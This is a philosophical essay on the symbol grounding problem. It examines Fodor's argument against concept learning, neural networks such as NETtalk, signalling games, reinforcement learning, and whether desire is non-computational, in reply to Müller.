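An animal that needs food might learn to tell cherries from other food, and so acquire a symbol that means "cherry". Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept this way, because learning it would require having it already. A concept is a part of a thought, such as the part that all thoughts about cherries share. If Fodor is right, his argument supports Müller's step 5, the premise that a system can acquire meaning only with the help of intentional states it already has.

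### Fodor's case against learning concepts

In a typical experiment on concept learning, people look at shapes of different sizes and colours and work out which ones the experimenter calls a "dax". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. A participant might guess that daxes are red, then change her mind when a small blue square turns out to be one. To reach the right answer, she must already be able to think of things as small or red. The experiment only teaches her that the word "dax" goes with that thought.

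The Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005) is the transcript of a symposium at which Fodor set out his original argument in three steps:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis and confirm it.
2. Some concepts are primitive, meaning that they have no simpler concepts as parts. A hypothesis about what a primitive concept applies to has to use that same concept, so nobody can learn it by testing hypotheses.
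3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people don't learn most of their concepts. The third step may seem odd, since the concept of a bachelor apparently consists of "unmarried" and "man", but *50,000 Innate Concepts* explains that Fodor came to think very few words have definitions like this.

By 2005 Fodor thought he could do without the third step. To learn the concept of a bachelor, someone has to confirm that it is the concept of an unmarried man, which requires thinking about unmarried men. Fodor held that anyone who can think about being an unmarried man already has the concept of a bachelor, so she can't learn that one either. This version is less convincing, because a person who understands "unmarried" and "man" but has never put them together surely gains something when she does. The original argument about primitive concepts matters more here, because it concerns where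 the first meanings come from.

Fodor added that an unlearned concept need not be innate. Experience might trigger it, much as happens with imprinting in animals. He did not count this as learning, because learning requires evidence that supports what the person comes to think. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, illustrate the difference with someone who acquires the concept of Saturn on first seeing a swan.

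They also explain why the argument seems to apply to artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, called weights. Training only selects one setting of the weights from those that were possible before it started. But a setting that a network could reach is not a representation that it already has. Similarly, a newborn could grow up to speak Dutch or Thai, but it doesn't follow that she already has a concept for every word in both languages.

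### Replies that start from other representations

Most of Fodor's critics reject his first step, because people can also learn without testing hypotheses. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis start from a causal theory of content and set out how someone might acquire a new primitive concept. Philosophers use the term "sustaining mechanism" for whatever maintains the causal connection between a symbol and the thing it is about.

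Suppose a child meets hedgehogs and notices their spines, snouts and shuffling walk. She forms a new mental symbol that these features trigger, and she assumes that the animals share some hidden nature. The features keep her symbol connected to hedgehogs, but they don't define it, since she can accept that a hedgehog without spines is still a hedgehog. So "spiny" is not part of her new concept, and she never had to test the hypothesis that it meant "hedgehog". Fodor eventually accepted that processes like this don't involve testing hypotheses, but he replied that innate constraints determine which concept a person ends up with.

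The psychologist Susan Carey, in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, reports that children use number words for about a year and a half before they work out how these words represent number. A child who understands "one" may spend six to nine months using "two" for any group of more than one. At first the words have little meaning beyond their places in a memorised list. The child can also keep track of a few objects at a time, and eventually comes to connect adding an object with moving on to the next word. Carey calls this process bootstrapping. Shea (2011), in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content*, suggests that it avoids Fodor's argument because Carey doesn't require every step to be a rational inference from what the child already represents.

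Both accounts still start from representations, whether of spines and snouts or of objects. Carey accepts this. She thinks learning always operates on representations, so the first episode of learning must start with innate ones, including the concept of an object. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes a 1985 experiment that supports her. Four-month-old infants watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they were bored. The researchers then placed a block in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the hidden block than when the block stopped it, so they apparently expected the block to still be there. Four months is early, but it leaves time for some learning.

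Mark Bickhard and his co-author Allen objected that the first representations cannot have come from earlier ones, so some process must produce representations from things that represent nothing. They asked why that process couldn't also occur in infants. Carey answers that by "innate" she means only "not learned", so anyone who says that some representations come from something other than learning agrees with her that some are innate.

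Carey is right by her own definition. But that definition would also cover a representation that first arose when a baby was two months old, from light and brain changes that were not about anything. So her answer allows an origin that Müller's premise rules out.

Allen and Bickhard also suggested that an infant might form a group of new mental symbols that at first have meaning only through their relations to one another. Carey grants this is possible, but she asks what would ever lead an infant to do it and says she would need to see a plausible worked example.

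### A network that learned to read aloud

In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Nicholas Shea argues that Fodor and many of his critics both assume that psychology can explain a new representation only as a transition that makes sense given the content of earlier ones. Shea starts instead with states that merely carry information, as a tree's rings do about its age. He argues, with worked examples, that learning can use such correlations to build a state that does have content. This still counts as learning because what the system acquires depends systematically on what it has encountered.

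His best-known example is NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, describe how it works:

1. Seven neighbouring letters or spaces determine which of 203 input units are active, with 29 units for each position.
2. The input units affect 80 "hidden" units, which have no direct connection to the text or to the answer. How strongly one unit affects another depends on the weight of the connection between them.
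3. The hidden units affect 26 output units, whose pattern of activity is a code for the sound of the middle letter.
4. During training, the learning procedure compares this pattern with the correct one and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

Before training, the weights were random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. The activity of the hidden units already varied with the text, so it carried information about letters and, indirectly, about sounds. But it did not fall into groups that matched any difference between sounds, and nothing in the network used such a difference.

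With training, the network soon distinguished vowels from consonants, but it gave all vowels one sound and all consonants another, so it seemed to babble. After fifty passes through 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech, it chose the right sound 95% of the time. Without more training, it got 78% right on 439 further words from the same child, so it had not just memorised the first set.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined what the hidden units were doing in a network trained on common words. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", they recorded the average activity of each of the 80 hidden units, which gave a list of 80 numbers. When they grouped similar lists together, the main division completely separated vowels from consonants. They repeated this with three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely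 different, but the groups were nearly the same. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. This fits Shea's view that a pattern across many units can represent something even though the individual units do not.

Whether the pattern for vowels represents vowels depends on the theory of content. Shea first applies Fodor's theory, which relies on asymmetric dependence among a symbol's causes. The vowel pattern also correlates with certain combinations of letters. Shea argues that this correlation depends on the one with vowels, since training produced it only because telling vowels from consonants helped the network find the right sounds.

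However, that concerns how the link arose, and Fodor required the dependence to hold now. The trained network receives only letters. If English speakers began to pronounce those letters as consonants, the letters would still trigger the same pattern. If the letters stopped triggering it, vowels would too. Fodor's conditions therefore seem to imply that the pattern means the letters.

Shea's own theory, which combines information with use, gives a clearer result. The vowel pattern carried information about vowels, and training kept the pattern because the output layer used that information to narrow down the choice of sound. So the pattern represents vowels after training, although nothing in the hidden layer did so before. The input units may have represented letters all along, but they only helped cause the new representation, since nobody gave the network a definition of "vowel" in terms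 of letters.

### Who supplied the right answers

People had to supply the correct sounds for NETtalk to learn. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also chose the output code, in which most units stand for features of speech, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes a sound. No unit stands for "vowel", but three stand for vowel height, and others stand for types of consonant, such as stops and nasals. The distinction between vowels and consonants that appeared in the hidden layer was therefore largely implicit in the correct answers used for training.

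Shea says the output represents speech sounds because the modellers treated it that way and measured the error accordingly. This meaning is borrowed, like that of the word "End" on a washing machine. Müller could reply that the hidden pattern's meaning is borrowed too.

That reply is partly right. Only the difference between two sets of numbers affected the network's weights, and it would have had the same effect if nobody had understood the numbers. Nobody decided in advance that a particular hidden pattern should mean "vowel"; the researchers discovered the patterns afterwards. But the answers counted as *correct* only because people wanted the network to pronounce English. If they had wanted it to lisp, they would have given it other answers, and some of the sounds it now gets right would have been mistakes. NETtalk's hidden layer needed no intentional states of its own to begin with,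 but its standard of success depended on the intentional states of people.

Some networks, such as the competitive networks Shea mentions, learn without being given correct answers. They sort their inputs into groups of similar items. It is harder to explain how such a network could put an item in the wrong group, because nothing depends on where the item goes.

A baby learning to recognise faces does better on both counts. According to a theory that Shea takes from the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson, newborns tend to follow anything with roughly the layout of a face, even half an hour after birth. This gives another system in the brain plenty of faces to learn from, and that system gradually learns to tell people apart. In time the baby can recognise a particular man, John, from many angles. Nobody labels John's face for her, and it matters whether she recognises him correctly,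 because she treats him differently from strangers.

On Shea's theory, the newborn's tendency to look at faces probably already represents faces, so she starts with some content. But the tendency only directs her gaze, and her representation of John is new content that isn't built from it.

### Two birds and two trees

In 1969 David Lewis introduced signalling games, which can show how signals might acquire meaning without a teacher. For example, two birds feed together on cherries that appear in either a left tree or a right tree. One bird, the sender, sees which tree has the cherries and makes call A or call B. The other, the receiver, hears the call but can't see the cherries, and flies left or right. If it finds the cherries, both birds eat. They do best with a code, such as A for left and B for right, or the reverse.

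According to Lewis, players would keep to such a code because each wants the cherries and expects the other to follow it. This explains what the calls mean, but it relies on players whose beliefs and desires already have content. The philosopher Brian Skyrms kept the game but replaced the players' reasoning with reinforcement, as Barrett and Zollman (2008) explain in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*.

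It is easiest to describe the learning with urns, which stand for each bird's tendencies. The sender has one urn for each tree, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each call, starting with one ball marked "left" and one marked "right". A round goes like this:

1. Cherries appear in one of the trees, with equal chances.
2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that tree and makes the call marked on it.
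3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that call and flies in the direction marked on it.
4. Both birds put their balls back. If the receiver found the cherries, each bird also adds another ball like the one it drew.

In the first round, the receiver has an even chance of finding the cherries, whatever the call. Suppose the cherries are on the left, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws "left". The sender's urn for the left tree now holds two As and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two "lefts" and one "right".

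If the cherries are on the left again, the birds can succeed in two ways. The sender may call A and the receiver fly left, with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Or the sender may call B and the receiver fly left anyway, with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The total chance of success has risen to 11/18, or 61%. If the cherries are on the right, the chance of success has fallen to 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or 42%.

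But B is now the better call for the right tree, because the receiver flies right half the time when it hears B and only a third of the time when it hears A. The next success on the right is more likely to strengthen B than A, so a code starts to form even though neither bird has a plan.

| What has happened so far | Chance of success, cherries on the left | Chance of success, cherries on the right | Overall |
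|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One success with A on the left | 61% | 42% | 51% |
| The same, then one success with B on the right | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Eight successes with A on the left and eight with B on the right | 82% | 82% | 82% |

A few lucky rounds do not guarantee a code, since other successes could strengthen the opposite habits. But Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that, with probability 1, the birds' proportion of successful rounds approaches 100%. Each of the two possible codes emerges half the time.

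The main danger is that the birds might go on babbling, with the sender ignoring the trees and the receiver ignoring the calls. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of all the sender's balls that are As and Bs in the urn for the left tree, and let *c* and *d* be the shares that are As and Bs in the urn for the right tree. The proof uses the quantity

*Q* = *ad* − *bc*.

*Q* is zero when the sender is equally likely to call A whichever tree has the cherries. It starts at zero, and the first success makes it positive or negative. The mathematicians showed that whenever *Q* is not zero, learning on average pushes it further from zero, until the birds reach one of the codes. They also showed that *Q* cannot settle at zero, because chance keeps disturbing it.

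### More trees, and codes that get stuck

Perfect codes are not guaranteed in larger games. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated each game a thousand times, with a million rounds per run, and counted a run as a failure if fewer than 80% of its rounds succeeded. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states, signals and acts, 21.9% with four, and 59.4% with eight.

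In the failed runs with three states, players still succeeded about two-thirds of the time, twice as often as by chance. In the bird example, they had two calls for one tree and a single call for both of the others. They were stuck because neither bird could improve the result by changing alone. If the sender began using one of the first tree's two calls for another tree, the receiver would still fly to the first tree. More time did not help much. With four states, 19 of 100 runs still failed after a hundred million rounds.

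Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, later proved that learning can settle permanently on imperfect codes of this kind. Imperfect codes are more common when some states are likelier than others. When one of three states came up 80% of the time and the others 10% each, none of Barrett's 100 runs produced a perfect code.

These failures depend on the learning rule. In the basic game, an unsuccessful round changes nothing. When Barrett had players remove one ball after each failure as well as add one after each success, the proportion of four-state runs that passed the 80% mark rose from 78.1% to 99.2%. When they removed two balls, the proportion was only 76.0%, apparently because the penalty interfered with learning what worked. Barrett and Zollman found that players who forget some of their past also do better, because they are less tied to early habits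 that only partly worked. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer proved that players who consider their options one at a time reach a perfect code with any number of states, however unequal the states' probabilities.

Even an imperfect code gives the calls some meaning. A call that the birds use for both the middle tree and the right tree presumably means "middle or right". Causal theories had trouble with "or" meanings because such meanings made errors count as true. That problem doesn't arise here, because the birds have learned to use the call for both trees, and using it when the cherries are on the left is still a mistake.

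### What the payoff does

Müller could object, as with the rats, that the sender already perceives things. But the model requires only that cherries in the left tree cause the sender to draw from one urn rather than the other. A light-sensitive cell could provide that causal link without representing anything.

Exactly what a call comes to mean is less clear. "There are cherries on the left" and "fly left" fit the birds' behaviour equally well, because each tree has only one right response. Hutto and Myin would presumably say that the call is useful rather than true. On the theories of Papineau and Shea, however, it has content, because reinforcement preserved it for its correlation with cherries in a certain tree. If those theories are right, the birds have acquired a meaningful signal without using an earlier one, and step 5 is false.

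Reinforcement needed a difference between success and failure to give the calls this meaning. Suppose the birds added a ball after every round, whether or not they found cherries. The proportion of As in each of the sender's urns would then settle at an arbitrary value. The two values would almost certainly differ, so the calls would carry information about the trees by accident. But the receiver's flights would be just as arbitrary, and no call would be a mistake.

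So the payoff settles which outcomes the birds' habits are for, as desire did in Lewis's version. Neither bird has to represent the payoff. The rule adds a ball when the birds eat, and it would work the same way in creatures that could not think about eating. In a computer simulation, a programmer decides what counts as success, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did for NETtalk. A real bird's body works so that eating when hungry strengthens whatever the bird has just done, and nobody has to decide that it should.

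Shearer also simulated players who learn a shared code without any outside reward. They strengthen the link between a signal and a meaning whenever they use the signal for that meaning or guess that the other player did. But each player starts with a set of possible meanings and a probability for each, so this version avoids outside reward only by assuming content from the start.

Whether the payoff is a desire depends on what counts as a desire. On Dretske's account, thirst is a desire for water because it makes water rewarding. By that standard, a hungry bird that finds cherries rewarding already wants them, although it may have no representation of them. Müller would then be right that the calls get their meaning with the help of a desire, but that desire comes from what reinforces the bird's behaviour, not from earlier content. If a desire must represent what it is for, the birds' calls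 can acquire meaning without one.

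## Whether desire lies outside computation

A few lines of code could implement the rule that rewards the two birds. If the payoff in a signalling game counts as a desire, then a program can contain a desire, and desire can't be what distinguishes people from computers. So Müller must mean something more by desire than a payoff. He writes that the missing ingredient "has to be something that is not computational", but he doesn't explain what makes desire non-computational.

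The claim could mean any of four things:

1. No program is sufficient for desire, so a machine could run any program at all without wanting anything.
2. Desire requires feeling, such as pleasure or pain.
3. Desire requires a body with needs.
4. Desire depends on a system's history or surroundings, which no program fixes.

If desire requires feeling, a body or a certain history, then running a program isn't enough for desire unless it also guarantees these. Müller takes computationalism to be the claim that computation is sufficient for mental states, so this would already refute it. But he also wants desire to explain why computers *cannot* have meaningful symbols while people and other animals can. Computers have histories and surroundings too, so if those are all that desire adds to a program, a computer could have desires.

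### Playing the part of desire

Functionalists hold that a desire is whatever plays the causal role of desire, no matter what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the effects usually included in this role. Someone who wants tea tends to do what she thinks will get her some, enjoys the thought of it, and notices things that bear on whether she will get it. On most versions of the theory, a state with enough of these effects is a desire for tea, even if it lacks one or two.

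Programmers have long built software on a similar pattern. In a belief-desire-intention architecture, a program keeps separate records of how things are, what it should bring about and which plan it has chosen. A delivery robot might record that the front door is open, that a parcel should reach room 12, and that it will go in by the front door. If it finds the door locked, it corrects its record of the door, keeps the goal and picks another route. It uses the goal as Anscombe's shopper uses his list, and the record of the door as her detective uses his. Labelling some of the records "desires" doesn't show that the robot has desires, since a programmer could rename them "list B" without changing what the robot does. For a functionalist, all that matters is whether those records play the role that desires play.

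In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or as a ranking of such states, and argues that there are good reasons to credit many AI systems with desires. A critic might object that only the algorithm is real, but List replies that one could equally say that only the neurons are real in a person. When someone raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee, the intention to vote "yes" makes the difference. The arm would have stayed down without that intention, and would still have gone up with it in other similar circumstances. A description of the exact brain state is too detailed to show this. If a machine's goals explain its actions better than its low-level steps do, List counts that as evidence that the goals are real, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity.

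This is a good answer to the complaint that a machine is "only" circuits. It doesn't answer Müller, because List defines a desire as a representation, and Müller doubts that anything in a computer represents something to the computer itself.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the main theories of desire to language agents, programs that store observations and goals as English sentences and use a language model to plan from them. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and used their answers in its plans. If desiring something means being disposed to bring it about given one's beliefs, the agent apparently wanted a party. Interpretationists should agree, because the agent's many conversations make little sense without that goal.

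Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think the agent passes Fodor's test, on which a desire is an inner sentence that has a meaning and causes behaviour. The stored sentences do cause behaviour, but they get their meaning from people who speak English. Someone who accepts Müller's question can't assume that the sentences mean anything to the agent. The argument from dispositions is better because it relies on what the agent does rather than on what its files mean in English.

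Even so, functionalism doesn't quite show that a *program* is enough for a particular desire. The role of wanting a cherry includes reaching for cherries, and a program doesn't determine which objects are there for the machine's arm to reach. With a different camera and conveyor belt, the same program might sort glass beads. So a functionalist can accept that desire depends partly on surroundings. The program may determine that something in the machine functions as a desire, and the surroundings would help determine what the desire is for.

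### Learning from a number

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a number called the reward, which it receives after each action. Its aim, as engineers define the task, is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The program estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and corrects these estimates when they turn out wrong. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the formula for the correction, often called the reward prediction error:

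error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the program's estimate of the total reward to come from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the next situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a simulated fruit picker starts each trip at a gate. It walks to a tree, which earns nothing, and then picks a cherry, which earns 10 and ends the trip. Both estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program adds half of each estimate's error to that estimate.

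| Trip | Error on walking | New estimate for walking | Error on picking | New estimate for picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the second trip, the error on walking is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, because the picker now expects a reward at the tree. After many trips, the estimates approach 9 for walking and 10 for picking, and the errors approach 0. The picker comes to favour walking, though it never earns a reward itself, because it leads to the tree. If the cherry is then missing, the error on picking is about −10, and the estimate for picking falls.

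Something similar seems to happen in animals' brains. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes a 1992 experiment in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, cells that release dopamine became more active when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light instead of the juice, which was as good as before but no longer surprising.

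Some programs also learn a model of their surroundings and use it to look several steps ahead before they act. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that look ahead this way can act for reasons.

### What a reward system wants

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder built a theory of desire on this kind of learning and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. On this theory, a person wants something for its own sake when the brain's reward system treats it as a reward, and a reward is whatever sets off this kind of learning. Pober retells an example in which a beginner called Juan steps back in sync with his dance partner, who smiles. If the smile makes Juan's brain release a positive learning signal, he wanted his partner to smile, or wanted the approval that the smile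 showed.

The signal lasts only a moment, but Juan can want approval while he is asleep. Schroeder therefore identifies the desire with a lasting arrangement in the brain, which produces the signal whenever Juan represents himself as getting what he wants. Pober compares this arrangement to a light bulb, which is there even when it is off.

Feeling and movement play no part in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a creature could then want sunny days without enjoying them or acting to bring them about, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. This implication is hard to accept. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder's argument also confuses two meanings of "reward". People ordinarily use the word for something a person has deserved or knowingly worked for, but a thing can strengthen a habit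 without being a reward in that sense. Schroeder has a better argument that doesn't depend on the word. He claims that one brain system is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and patterns of attention that people associate with desire, so desire is that system. Pober notes that some neuroscientists doubt whether the circuit Schroeder picked out computes reward.

If Schroeder is right, desire seems entirely computational. Pober defines the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation that links them, so a machine that did the same calculation would apparently have a reward system too.

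Such a machine need not want high numbers. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which states that all goals "can be well thought of as maximization" of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas. Even if every goal can be described this way, it doesn't follow that a learner wants the signal. The fruit picker's number arrives once the cherry is in the basket and changes the picker's estimates, but nothing in the program has to represent the number as worth getting.

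Suppose someone installs a button by the gate that gives the picker 20 without any cherry. A picker that has never pressed the button isn't drawn to it. If it presses the button by accident a few times, it will start to prefer the button to the tree. A person who would become addicted to a drug if she tried it doesn't already want the drug, and the same seems true of the picker.

Schroeder's theory has trouble with cases like this. Pober imagines Marge, who feels sick at the thought of frogs' legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Because they trigger reward learning as soon as she eats them, Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along. Schroeder could say that she had always wanted things that taste like chicken, and didn't know that frogs' legs do. Pober prefers to identify desires with what the reward system *expects* to be rewarding, so that Marge acquired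 her desire at dinner. His main argument is that a desire has to get someone to act before she has what she wants, whereas a response to a reward comes only after she has received it. This argument is convincing, and Pober's view also gives the natural answer about the button.

A reward of 10 doesn't determine whether the fruit picker wants a cherry or a certain weight. If the reward comes from a scale under the basket, a bead of the right weight would earn as much as a cherry.

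Schroeder has a way to separate them, but it doesn't help Müller. As Pober explains, Schroeder holds that a desire gets its content from the same capacities for perceiving and thinking that give beliefs theirs. Juan can want his partner's approval only because he can already represent approval. Dretske's original version allowed a newborn's hunger to be for milk before the baby had any idea of milk, but in Schroeder's version the representation has to come first, so desire can't give the first representation its content.

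Reinforcement learning usually has the same order built in, with one component that represents situations and another that assigns rewards to them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes a framework in which both arise together from the agent's goal. A fruit picker's goal might then determine whether the picker distinguishes ripe cherries from unripe ones at all. This is close to what Müller's suggestion needs, because wanting would help shape what a system can represent, but the framework is computational.

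### Simulated rain

Searle thinks original intentionality rests on consciousness. As Schweizer summarises the view, conscious thoughts present their objects to the thinker, and consciousness comes from the physical activity of the brain, not from symbol manipulation. Searle calls his position biological naturalism. In his 1980 article he compared intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, and observed that nobody expects to get milk or sugar by simulating them on a computer. He allowed that something other than a brain might have the same causal powers, but argued that running a program isn't enough to give a machine those powers.

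Müller's remark about modelling a hurricane has the same purpose, but it can't show that desire is non-computational. Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on whether the real thing consists in how its parts are organised or in what they are made of. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, while a simulated calculator does add, so someone has to establish first that desire is more like rain than like addition. Müller himself mentions the possibility that minds are a special case, and that modelling one would produce one. Thirst seems to have some of each, since a dry mouth is like rain and the plan to walk to the tap is more like addition.

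Theories that tie desire to pleasure give a reason to think desire is like rain, in that simulating it doesn't produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a simple version, in which to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. The philosopher Galen Strawson defended such a theory partly by imagining creatures that can't act but are pleased by some things and not by others. These creatures seem to have desires, while Schroeder's immobile creature, which learns but feels nothing, seems to most people to have none. The two examples support the view that desire depends on feeling, although intuitions about creatures so unlike any we know are weak evidence.

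Warren Quinn imagines a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man gets no pleasure from it and can't give any reason for doing it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say he *wants* the radios on. Schroeder and Arpaly can explain this without assuming that desire requires feeling, since the man's reward system need not treat a playing radio as a reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest another difference between his disposition and ordinary desires, which lead to action through reasoning about how to reach one's basic goals. A program could have either of these features.

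Evidence also suggests that pleasure and reward learning are separate. Rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through that system. This counts against the view of Carolyn Morillo, who argued that pleasure is the release of dopamine by the reward system and that desires are episodes of pleasure. If desire belongs with reward learning, as Schroeder thinks, pleasure is at most a common effect of desire.

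Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that if desire requires pleasure, and machines can't be conscious, then machines have no desires, but they doubt that desire requires pleasure. A person might act out of duty without pleasure, and if aliens landed, we could find out what they wanted before we knew whether they felt anything. Many philosophers also explain pleasure in terms of desire, because a hot bath and a finished crossword feel quite different and may have in common only that people want the experience. On that view, we can't define desire in terms of pleasure.

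Another tradition treats desire as a kind of evaluation. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, trace it back at least to Aristotle and complain that most recent philosophers assume that desires are motivations. If wanting to swim in the river means seeing a swim as good, desire may well be more than a disposition to act. But then desire needs more content from the start, since the swimmer has to represent both the swim and its goodness.

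### What feeling would have to add

Müller's proposal therefore faces a dilemma. If desire is whatever plays the role of desire, a program in suitable surroundings might have it. In that case desire isn't what computers lack, and step 4 of Müller's argument is in doubt, because a machine whose symbols mean nothing to it might still want something. If desire also requires feeling or life, a program may well lack it, but then someone has to show that feeling or life is what gives symbols their content.

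It is hard to show that feeling determines what a thought is about. Schweizer agrees with Searle that consciousness comes from the brain, but argues that it is not enough to make a thought be about one thing rather than another. The difficulty doesn't depend on his doubts about original intentionality, since Putnam's doubles on Earth and Twin Earth take the same pleasure in a drink but mean different liquids by "water".

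Feeling could still be necessary without being sufficient. Strawson holds that a state can't be about anything unless it involves consciousness. If he is right, a machine without consciousness has no meaningful symbols. But perceptions and beliefs would need consciousness as much as desires do, so there would no longer be a special reason to consider desire the missing ingredient.

The most promising role for feeling is to make success and failure matter to the system itself. NETtalk's mistakes were mistakes only because people wanted it to pronounce English, whereas a burnt hand is bad for its owner whatever anyone else wants. Feeling would therefore give a system its own standard of success, not a programmer's. But a bacterium's needs seem to provide such a standard without any feeling, and needs alone don't make a symbol mean "cherry" rather than "food".

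### The same program with a different past

The claim that desire depends on history is more plausible, and reinforcement learning supports it. Butlin discusses DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games as well as people do, using only the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. Some actions earned no points immediately but were needed to reach situations where high scores were possible, and DQN learned to choose them for that reason.

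Butlin then considers a second system, which engineers train to copy DQN. They give it a list of situations and the move DQN would make in each, and correct it until it matches. Both systems then play the same way. Butlin argues that only DQN is an agent with a goal, because only DQN's training was sensitive to the later results of its moves. The copy makes a move because that move was on the list. DQN keeps its goal even if engineers switch off its learning, because the goal depends on how it was trained.

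Butlin's claim is about particular systems, not algorithms, so on his view a machine that got DQN's settings by accident would have no goal. He accepts the parallel conclusion that Swampman would not be an agent when he first stepped out of the swamp. People who find that conclusion absurd will object here too, since the accidental machine would play exactly as DQN does. Butlin also writes about goals and agency, and someone could hold that a desire is more than a goal.

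Still, if he is right about goals, they are non-computational in the sense that no program guarantees that a system has one. The same is true of surroundings and, to some extent, of bodies. Yet his main example of something with a goal is a computer. A robot that has spent a month learning to find its charger also has a past, a place and a battery that runs down, none of which its program supplies. Unlike a bacterium, it can run again after it stops if someone recharges it. Unless that difference or the robot's lack of feeling matters to what its states are about, the robot could have the non-computational ingredient Müller was looking for.

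## Robots and language models: where their goals come from

A robot may have the goal of reaching its charger, but only because engineers gave it that goal. Researchers who study symbol grounding disagree about whether this matters. If a system is supposed to acquire meanings for itself, perhaps it should not start with a goal its makers chose.

### Nothing built in, nothing brought in

The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi set the strictest terms. In 2005 they reviewed eight proposed solutions to the symbol grounding problem and concluded that all eight assumed some meaning at the outset. They judged the proposals by what they call the zero semantic commitment condition. In the version that Müller quotes from a later book by Floridi, it has three parts:

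1. The system has no innate meanings.
2. Nobody who already understands meanings supplies them from outside.
3. The system may have capacities and resources of its own.

Taddeo and Floridi (2007) then described an agent that they thought met the condition. It consists of two machines. The first acts on its surroundings, while the second monitors the first machine's internal states and attaches symbols to them. For example, a simple device can follow a wall because its sensor directly controls its motors. When the device turns to stay beside the wall, the first machine is in a certain internal state, and the second labels that state with a symbol. At first the symbol stands only for the state, but the state goes with a particular action, so the symbol is also connected to what the device does. Floridi says the action's purpose plays no part in this. The device has no goals, so its designers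 did not have to build any in.

In 2015 Müller presented Floridi with a dilemma. If the device has no goals, no way of attaching symbols is better than any other, and the device is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which Floridi agrees involves no meaning. If the device has goals, some results count as success, and it breaks the condition by Floridi's own standards. Floridi had rejected earlier robots because their designers built in something that made certain data worth keeping, and another system because a competent language user told it when it had succeeded.

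The first half of the dilemma is persuasive. Without a difference between success and failure, the calls in a signalling game may carry information, but no call can be a mistake. The second half is weaker. Müller himself writes that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no semantics. If he is right, a system that starts with a goal need not start with any meanings, so the third part of the condition would permit it. Floridi can't say this without taking back his verdict on the earlier robots, but that verdict looks too strict anyway.

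In 2009 Müller suggested desire, an intentional state with a content of its own, as an ingredient of meaning. In 2015 he asked only that a system be directed at a goal, which he considers a minimal requirement for semantics and which a plant can meet. This change avoids the charge of circularity, but Müller then has to explain why a robot can't have a goal if a plant can. He bases his explanation on where the goal comes from.

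### Robots that agree on names

The AI researcher Luc Steels announced in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem "has been solved". His evidence came from robots that play language games with one another. They have bodies, sensors and motors, and nobody controls them once an experiment starts. In a typical game, two robots look at the same objects. The speaker picks one, say a red ball, and says a word for it, inventing one if necessary. The hearer points to whatever it associates with the word. If that is the red ball, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the features they used to pick the ball out. If not, the speaker points to the ball and the hearer corrects its link. Over many games, a group of robots comes to share a set of words and the categories they stand for, such as a range of colours, without anyone telling them which words to use or which things to group together.

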